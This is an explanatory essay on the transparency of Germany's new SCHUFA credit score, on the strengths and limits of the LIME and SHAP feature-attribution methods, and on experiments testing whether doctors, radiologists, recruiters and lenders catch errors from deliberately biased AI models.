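The bank may also use information other than the public score. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA has further models, including one for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). Companies can also request additional credit data (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). SCHUFA rejects the accusation that it lacks transparency, and it did say before the launch that its promise of "one score for all" would not cover highly individual models. Still, a person refused a mortgage could check every point in the public score and learn nothing about the score the bank relied on.

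### Did simplification make the score less accurate?

SCHUFA's scores come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that estimates the probability of an event, in this case that someone fails to pay. In its basic form, the method calculates

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the event, each x is a fact about the person, and each b is the weight of that fact. Because the terms are simply added together, such a model converts easily into points.

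The old models also used interactions, which are terms such as b₃x₁x₂ that make the effect of one fact depend on another. The effect of a new credit card could depend on how many cards and accounts someone already had and how old they were. SCHUFA's Andre Muhle told heise online that six factors mattered when someone applied for a card, each of them "statistically highly significant". So when people asked what a new card would do to their score, SCHUFA could only answer "It depends on the individual case".

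For the new score, SCHUFA aimed to remove interactions between factors as far as possible and to favour factors whose effect runs in one direction, so that more new loans, for example, always mean more risk. It also ruled out complex AI models because they would be harder to explain.

All this discards information that helped to predict defaults. Muhle acknowledged that dropping hard-to-explain factors made the model worse at separating good risks from bad ones. But he said that newer data, covering changes such as the growth of small loans and online shopping, had roughly offset the loss, so SCHUFA's overall accuracy would stay the same.

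That is plausible, since the old industry scores were based on data from 2014. But Muhle was speaking before the model was final, and the report of his remarks gives no accuracy figure for either model. The comparison also favours simplification, because a complex model trained on the newer data might have been more accurate than both. The difference between that model and the points table would be the accuracy lost by making the score explainable. SCHUFA promised an external scientific assessment. To be useful as assurance, the assessment would have to include that third model and report how well each one predicted defaults among people whose data SCHUFA had not used to build it.

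### What the points leave open about fairness

Before the redesign, vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* called for agencies to disclose how strongly each feature affects a score and in which direction. SCHUFA's table does this, yet people still complained to consumer advice centres after the launch. vzbv analysed detailed cases from March to May 2026. One man with no debts and more than €300,000 in readily available money considered himself harmed by his score of 695. Others lost points for switching banks to avoid fees. Someone who wanted to correct how long they had lived at their address was told to supply an official certificate and pay for it. These cases were selected as striking examples, so they do not show how common such problems are.

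Some of these people misunderstood what the score measures. SCHUFA uses records of contracts and payments to predict whether someone will pay, and a large savings balance is not among the criteria in the table. Others understood the criteria but thought them unfair. One person asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA replies, in effect, that people who have recently moved are more likely to have difficulty paying.

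According to the table, moving house after 20 years lowers the score by 94 points. Three separate inquiries for accounts or cards within a year lower it by 117 if the person had none before. The combined loss of 211 points is larger than the 164 for a newly settled default. Someone who moves to another city for work and looks for a better bank could therefore lose more points than someone who ignored two reminders and then paid.

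The timing of inquiries also matters, because SCHUFA counts several inquiries within 28 days as one. Blasek points out that opening three accounts or cards in that time would leave a person with 82 points, while opening them over three months would leave that person with none. Blasek asks whether people have gone from one black box into the next, because SCHUFA publishes the points but justifies them mainly by saying that its statistics support them. Blasek still welcomes the much greater clarity and the removal of age and place of residence from the score.

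Age still affects the score indirectly. According to Biallo, a consumer finance publication, SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria. But someone who signs their first bank contract at 18 cannot get all 69 points for the contract's age until they are 38. The age of a bank contract is therefore a proxy for a person's age, as is the age of their oldest credit card, another of the twelve criteria. Time at an address may work in the same way, because young adults move often. Recent immigrants face a related problem, because SCHUFA calculates no score for a person if it has known of them for less than six months and has no record of a bank contract.

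A proxy isn't necessarily unfair, since younger people may default more often. The points alone can't show whether it is fair. Suppose a bank rejects everyone below 700, including 30% of reliable 22-year-olds but only 5% of reliable 50-year-olds. The table would not show this difference in false positive rates. To find it, SCHUFA would have to compare scores with later payments separately for each age group. Even that would be difficult, because people who were refused a loan never had the chance to repay it.

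Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that consumer advisers think young people's complaint is only partly justified, and that regional banks use additional factors to judge their customers. These factors may help a 22-year-old with a steady salary and a short credit history, but they also make the decision depend partly on information outside the public points table.

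## LIME and SHAP: what explanation methods show about a model

SCHUFA's points table shows how the score is calculated, so it needs no separate explanation. To explain a neural network, or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, data scientists often use feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which produce a number for each input. A bank might quote these numbers in a refusal letter or show them to an auditor. Their meaning is easiest to see with a model simple enough to check by hand.

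### A small lending model

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant 580 points, adds one point for each €1,000 of annual income, up to 40 points, and subtracts 20 points from anyone who lives in the Northside district. Half of the applicants live there. In the lender's data, everyone in Northside belongs to an ethnic minority and nobody elsewhere does. The data include a column for ethnicity, but the model does not use it.

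The average applicant gets 30 points for income, and income is unrelated to district. The average score is therefore 580 + 30 − 10 = 600. Ana lives in Northside and earns €30,000, so she scores 590. Ben lives elsewhere and earns €50,000, so he scores 620.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works with any model, because it only needs to submit inputs and collect the results. To explain Ana's score, LIME creates many variations of her application and has the lender's model score each one. It then fits a much simpler model to those scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives more weight to the variations that most resemble Ana. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

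L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, x is the applicant, πₓ is the weight given to each variation according to its closeness to x, L is the weighted error that g makes in reproducing f's scores, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

For Ana, LIME would correctly show that each extra €1,000 adds a point, that living in Northside subtracts 20 points, and that ethnicity makes no difference.

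Ben's score is harder to explain because his income is above €40,000, where the points stop rising. If LIME varies his income between €45,000 and €55,000, it shows that income makes no difference. If the range is €20,000 to €80,000, some of the values fall below €40,000, and LIME shows that higher income helps. Whoever runs LIME chooses the range, and the wider one would mislead Ben if he wanted to know whether a pay rise would improve his score.

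Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no weighted sum can be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear even for cases similar to the applicant's. They suggested measuring how well the simple model reproduces the original's results and giving the user that figure with the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's explanations also have uncertainty that users should not overlook.

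### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains the difference between a person's score and the average. For Ana that is −10 points. SHAP divides the difference using the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Here the players are the inputs. The calculation reveals Ana's inputs one at a time, notes how the expected score changes at each step, and averages the changes over every possible order:

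φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and Σ adds up the results for every such set. v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected score when i is also revealed. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

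Lundberg and Lee showed that, within a broad class of methods, only this division has three properties at once: the shares add up to the full difference, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes it contribute more. To calculate v(S), someone still has to decide how to fill in the inputs that are not yet known, so the proof does not make SHAP the only correct answer. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) pointed out that many Shapley values are in use despite the uniqueness result.

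### Two answers for Ana

Marginal (or interventional) SHAP fills in unknown inputs independently, by drawing them from all applicants. Conditional (or observational) SHAP instead follows the correlations in the data, so when Ana's minority status is a known input, it fills in Northside as the place she lives. Ana's income is average and unrelated to the other inputs, so both methods give it zero and the calculation can leave it out.

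| What is known about Ana | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither district nor ethnicity | 600 | 600 |
| District only | 590 | 590 |
| Ethnicity only | 600 | 590 |
| Both | 590 | 590 |

With marginal SHAP, revealing the district lowers the expected score by 10 whether it comes first or second, and revealing ethnicity never changes the expected score. The district therefore gets −10 and ethnicity gets 0. With conditional SHAP, revealing either input first lowers the expected score by 10, and revealing the other then changes nothing. Each input therefore gets −5, the average of −10 and 0.

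Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Marginal SHAP measures how the score changes when someone types a different value into one field of the application. Conditional SHAP measures how much a fact about Ana helps an observer predict her score. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used almost the same example to argue for the marginal version, on the grounds that only inputs the program uses can cause its output.

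Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans, replaced each applicant's highest-ranked inputs with average values, and checked how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when marginal SHAP ranked the inputs. The test almost guaranteed this result, because for this type of model marginal SHAP measures exactly how much the model's output changes when an input moves to its average.

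Conditional SHAP did better in their other experiment. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40, because it also gave credit to relevant genes when the model used correlated genes in their place. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, but not to a rejected borrower, because changing something the model doesn't use won't get them a loan.

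"We used SHAP" therefore leaves open whether the conditional or the marginal version was used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but assumed that inputs were independent to make it easier to compute, and the most common software uses the marginal version. Marginal SHAP requires the model to score Northside residents who don't belong to the minority, although the lender's data contain none. This is harmless here, but a complex model may behave erratically on combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data.

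### When one input is a protected trait

The lender could truthfully write, based on the marginal result, that ethnicity had no influence on the calculation. Yet minority applicants score 20 points lower on average than everyone else, because the district is a perfect proxy for ethnicity. The −5 from conditional SHAP reveals a connection between ethnicity and the score, but it doesn't correspond to anything the lender did. It would also be −5 if the lender had subtracted the 20 points directly for ethnicity, so conditional SHAP can't distinguish those two lenders, although a court might treat them very differently. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes splitting credit this way, for example between ZIP code and race, as technically correct but misleading about the source of discrimination.

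Chen and colleagues suggested that conditional SHAP could help detect a model's reliance on a trait that a developer has removed from its inputs. When they trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave that measure some importance, because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. They noted that simply checking correlations would also reveal such links.

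However, a model can approve groups at different rates even when conditional SHAP gives group membership a value of zero. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a counterexample that can be adapted to credit scores. Suppose half of one group scores 590 and half 610, while half of another group scores 580 and half 620. Both groups average 600, so knowing someone's group does not change their expected score. If the model doesn't use group membership, both versions of SHAP give group membership a value of zero for every applicant. But with a pass mark of 615, half of the second group gets a loan and nobody in the first group does. Comparing approval rates would reveal this difference.

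Another approach is to give correlated inputs a joint share, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes for groups of features. For Ana, district and ethnicity together get −10 in both versions of SHAP. This avoids an arbitrary split, though someone still has to inspect the model to learn which of the two inputs it uses.

### Disagreement between methods

LIME gives −20 for Ana's district because it compares her with an otherwise identical person outside Northside. Marginal SHAP gives −10 because it compares her with the average across applicants, half of whom live in Northside. For Ben's income, LIME with a narrow setting gives zero, while SHAP gives +10 because he gets 10 more points for income than average.

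Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared whether methods agreed on the top inputs, their order, and whether each counted for or against the person. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since the scales aren't comparable. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

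The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top inputs on two lists. One of these counts the inputs that appear on both lists, and the other three count those that also match in position, in direction, or in both. The remaining two measures compare the order of a chosen set of inputs. The researchers applied the measures to LIME, a form of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which track how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its inputs. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

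Agreement between the methods varied a great deal. For a neural network that rated defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, possibly because their data had 20 inputs instead of seven. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement).

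In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations. When they thought two explanations disagreed, about a third of their reasons for choosing one were that its method was better in general, and another third were that the result matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky in an audit, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected bias is likely to look wrong. Of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

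Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, as Ana's example shows, and their agreement does not prove that both are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This could make explanations less confusing for users, but a lender that trained its model this way could no longer treat agreement between methods as independent confirmation.

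### The same method after retraining

More recent work has found that a single method can give inconsistent results. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training. When inputs were correlated, SHAP's ranking of the most important ones could change. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and each can rank first in about half of the retrained models.

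A computer-checked proof shows that when inputs are collinear (they carry overlapping information), no ranking can include every input, be faithful to each model, and stay stable across retraining. The cause lies in the data. Nobody can tell from the lender's records whether a model should subtract points for Northside or for ethnicity, because both rules give every real applicant the same score. Yet marginal SHAP gives ethnicity 0 under one rule and −10 under the other. An audit that relies on SHAP to find proxies could therefore pass or fail the lender by chance.

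Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where inputs are interchangeable. This gives a more stable picture of what the data support. But only one of those models scored Ana, and she is entitled to know how that model produced her score.

### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two simple tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's result. In the first, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. If the map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network, which could only memorise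 the wrong answers. A useful map should change in this test too.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. Their maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without any trained model. With another method, Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers. People judging the map by eye could easily miss that it no longer agreed with the original on which pixels counted for or against the result.

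*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed substantially, and presented this as a sign that the maps show which parts of the image the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The test is therefore better suited to rejecting explanation methods than to approving them.

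### What the impossibility result rules out

Ben has already reached the cap, so earning more would not help him, although the SHAP value of +10 for his income seems to suggest that it would. An extra €5,000 would raise Ana's score by five points, even though SHAP gives her income zero, which seems to suggest that it doesn't matter.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem applies under the following conditions:

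- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the average. It is also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get alone. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The input can take a range of values around the person's own, as income can. The comparison data must also include some values beyond the range that the user is asking about.
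- The model could be any of a fairly flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size.

Suppose Ben uses a rule based on his +10 to decide whether more income would help or hurt him. The rule has a lowest probability of being right across all models where more income helps, and another across all models where it hurts. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is the total he would get by tossing a coin.

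The proof works because the attribution depends on the average over all applicants, including people very unlike Ben. Another model could also give him 40 points for income but subtract a point for each further €1,000. A designer can keep the average at 30 by adjusting the points for people with very different incomes. The attribution for Ben's income is then still +10, although a pay rise would lower his score under this model.

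The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but not every SHAP value misleads. If a model is a plain weighted sum, SHAP correctly identifies whether each input raises or lowers the output. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, conditional SHAP, or yes-or-no inputs such as Ana's district, though Bilodeau and colleagues expected a similar result for conditional SHAP. And SHAP might be more reliable on real models than in the worst case.

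Researchers trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Their alternative is to query the model directly. Ben can ask for his score at €51,000, €55,000 and €60,000, which also produces the kind of counterfactual the CJEU suggested for credit profiles. This takes many more queries when many inputs may interact. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 queries. That is practical for a lender with access to its own model, but not for a customer who has to request each answer.

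### Should lenders use simpler models instead?

Explanations can fail even when everyone is honest, and a company can also make them look clean for a biased model.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause serious harm. It recommends that organisations instead design models that people can interpret in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

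Simpler models can be as accurate as complex ones, contrary to the usual objection. In a small comparison from Krishna and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression, the method behind SCHUFA's scores, was as accurate as a neural network on the data about defendants (84% for both) and slightly more accurate on the German loan applicants (74% against 70%). The loan test included only 200 applicants, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lender would have gained anything from a neural network. These results don't extend to photographs and free text, because single pixels and words mean little by themselves.

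Interpretable models also need checking. Anyone who read the lender's three rules would see the deduction for Northside, but they would need the applicants' data to discover that it falls entirely on a minority. Still, they would know to check the deduction, and no choice between versions of SHAP could hide it.

The best reply to Rudin is that attributions help developers find faults in the models they use. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was 94% accurate on test data. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The program had learned a pattern specific to that collection, which would be useless for classifying posts from elsewhere.

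LIME did not have to be reliable in general for this to work, because the developers could check the suspicion it raised by counting words, then remove the headers and test the program again. The leukaemia experiment is similar, since a biologist would test the top-ranked genes in a laboratory before believing they mattered. A misleading attribution wastes some time in these uses, but if it appears in a refusal letter, people might never check it.

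### What an attribution report can support

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every such method depends on assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For Ana, an adequate statement would be: "In the current version of our model, living in Northside lowered your score by 10 points compared with the average applicant, according to marginal SHAP." An auditor with access to the model and the data could repeat that calculation. Other claims a lender might want to make need different evidence.

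| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A higher income would improve Ben's score | His score at several higher incomes, with everything else unchanged |
| District matters more than income in this kind of model | SHAP rankings from many retrained models, with ties reported |
| The model does not disadvantage the minority | Scores, approval rates and error rates for each group |
| Explanations help loan officers catch bad decisions | An experiment with loan officers |

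None of the explanation methods can show whether the 20-point deduction is justified. As with SCHUFA's proxies for age, that depends on repayment records, in this case on how they compare for people with similar incomes inside and outside Northside.

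## Experiments on human reviewers: do people catch a biased system?

Researchers have tested whether doctors, recruiters and bank staff correct a faulty system, and whether explanations help them. The results matter for human oversight in general, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and many similar rules rely on a person noticing when a system is wrong.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

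In 2023 the medical journal JAMA published a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and saw their examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient they judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

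According to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors, the first two of the nine cases included no AI predictions, to measure how accurate clinicians were on their own. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague.

Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each prediction with a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced it. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

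Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far each kind of help moved that figure.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

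The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval is −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made things slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss. The study gives hospitals no good reason to rely on heatmaps as a safeguard, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia and work out that the model was responding to age, because a heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not why that evidence mattered.

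Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

The clinicians in Jabbour's study worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient again or order another test, and their mistakes couldn't harm anyone. Doctors on a ward might do better because they can check further and have more at stake, or worse because they are busier.

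### Later trials with language models

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

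The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six AI recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial did not test whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Language models can also produce written explanations, which ought to be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points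 over working without AI, and the researchers concluded that it helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support that conclusion well. When the diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis alone. Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which every version was right or every version was wrong.

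The list of five diagnoses was the most dangerous format. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, although doctors normally use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early.

### Recruiters and lenders in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) examined hiring and lending in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. To get applicants whose performance they could measure, they first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. In a game that stood in for repaying a loan, the same people each received 100 units of money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to give back.

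The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. Their "generic" AI used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. Their "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. They had tried a fairness toolkit first, but it could not protect both traits at once.

Finally, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI, and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. The advice came with LIME explanations, displayed as pluses and minuses beside each characteristic. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

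The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) reports that professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but bias by nationality remained.

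The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The Joint Research Centre has described these results in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both descriptions are accurate, but the later one could suggest that professionals deferred to a biased system, when mostly they did not. The system's weak influence was still enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

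The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so this experiment tested whether people correct a bias they already know about. It did not test whether people can detect a hidden bias, which should be harder. A real employer would have more reason than the participants to correct a known bias, since discrimination could lead to a lawsuit.

### Why reviewers go wrong

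Automation bias fits the medical results best. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

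The recruiters and lenders ignored much of the AI's advice, which automation bias doesn't explain. Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it would help. Germans also tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and participants overruled the fair AI partly to suit such preferences. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

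Some reviewers have too little information to judge independently. The recruiters saw six facts about each applicant, and interviewees complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Bias is especially hard to see one case at a time. Suppose software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women. A recruiter could read every file carefully, correct some of the mistakes and never notice the difference, while an analyst with a table of results by sex could find it in minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over days or weeks and can have the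 system retrained.

Time pressure probably matters too, since a recruiter with hundreds of applications cannot reread them all. But neither Jabbour's study nor the Joint Research Centre's varied how much time reviewers had, so they can't show how large the effect is.

### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that requiring oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective, because the requirement makes it acceptable to use algorithms that governments would otherwise have to improve or abandon. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, others required officials to keep their discretion, and the strictest required oversight to be "meaningful". Most research suggested that people could not reliably do what any of these policies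 required.

One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in such tools, but allowed judges to consider the score as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green pointed out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court was relying on judges to spot errors they often cannot see.

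Human oversight also shifts blame onto the person overseeing the system. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thought that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the detective because they had chosen to use the system.

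Newer work supports much of this. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. The Joint Research Centre's results also undermine the assumption that a person will counteract a biased system, even after a warning.

Other recent trials show that well-designed oversight can work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also learned ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three other language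 models, so the light might well stay green if those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of responses from the model AMIE. The researchers report that overseeing cardiologists caught most hallucinations and that doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, but the trial is still some evidence that people can sometimes oversee AI.

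Green did not go that far. He called the potential for improvement an open empirical question and mentioned promising methods, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He proposed that an agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm. The successful trials strengthen the case for this rule because they show that oversight can be tested, and that its success depends on details that a bare requirement to involve a human does not specify.

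### How to measure oversight

The rate at which reviewers agree with the system is ambiguous without knowing which recommendations were right, as was the override log in the earlier hiring example. Yet Green notes that European and UK guidance warned that if people agree too often, the decision should count as solely automated.

Suppose three recruiters each review the same 100 recommendations to accept or reject an applicant, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

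| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Recruiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the software | 90 times | 90 times | 100 times |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Reviewers A and B both agree with the system 90% of the time, but A corrects every mistake, while B corrects none and adds ten more. C approves everything without reading it and still does better than B. A company that set a minimum number of overrides could push C into behaving like B. This is a realistic danger, because people's overrides tended to make decisions worse in several experiments that Green cites.

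The employer can tell these recruiters apart by seeding the recommendations with errors, as the medical trials did, and counting how many the recruiter overrules. It should also count the correct recommendations that the recruiter overrules. The seeded cases should be closed or invented applications, so that no real applicant loses a job because of the test. The errors should resemble the software's likely mistakes, because a recruiter who spots an absurd recommendation may still miss a plausible error.

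The test needs enough cases to estimate the catch rate precisely. A recruiter who catches seven of ten seeded errors could have a true catch rate between about 40% and 89%. If the recruiter catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%.

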